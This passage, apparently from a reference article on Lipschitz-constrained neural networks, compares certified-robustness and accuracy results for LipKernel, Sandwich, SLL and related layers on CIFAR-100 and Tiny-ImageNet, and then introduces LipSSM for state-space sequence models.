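LipKernel has not been tested on image datasets beyond MNIST, so the evidence on photographs is stronger for competing methods. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Wang and Manchester report a clean accuracy of 57.5% for their largest Sandwich network, compared with 54.8% for SLL, 52.2% for orthogonal layers and 31.6% for AOL. SLL used more than twice as many parameters as the others. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7% of test images at radius 0.14, compared with 23.0% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion. On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network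 did slightly better than Sandwich on the same measure, with 36.5% against 35.3%.

### State-space models

*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) extends the layer-wise condition to cascades of state-space models for sequences, in which $A$ is trainable and the memory can extend beyond the length of any fixed kernel. With a prescribed bound of 1, a search over inputs and parameters found Jacobian norms between 0.996 and 1. On a task of imitating a recurrent system with moderate memory, LipSSM had a normalized squared error of 0.0006, compared with 0.175 for the best LipKernel network, but LipSSM took about eight times as long to run.
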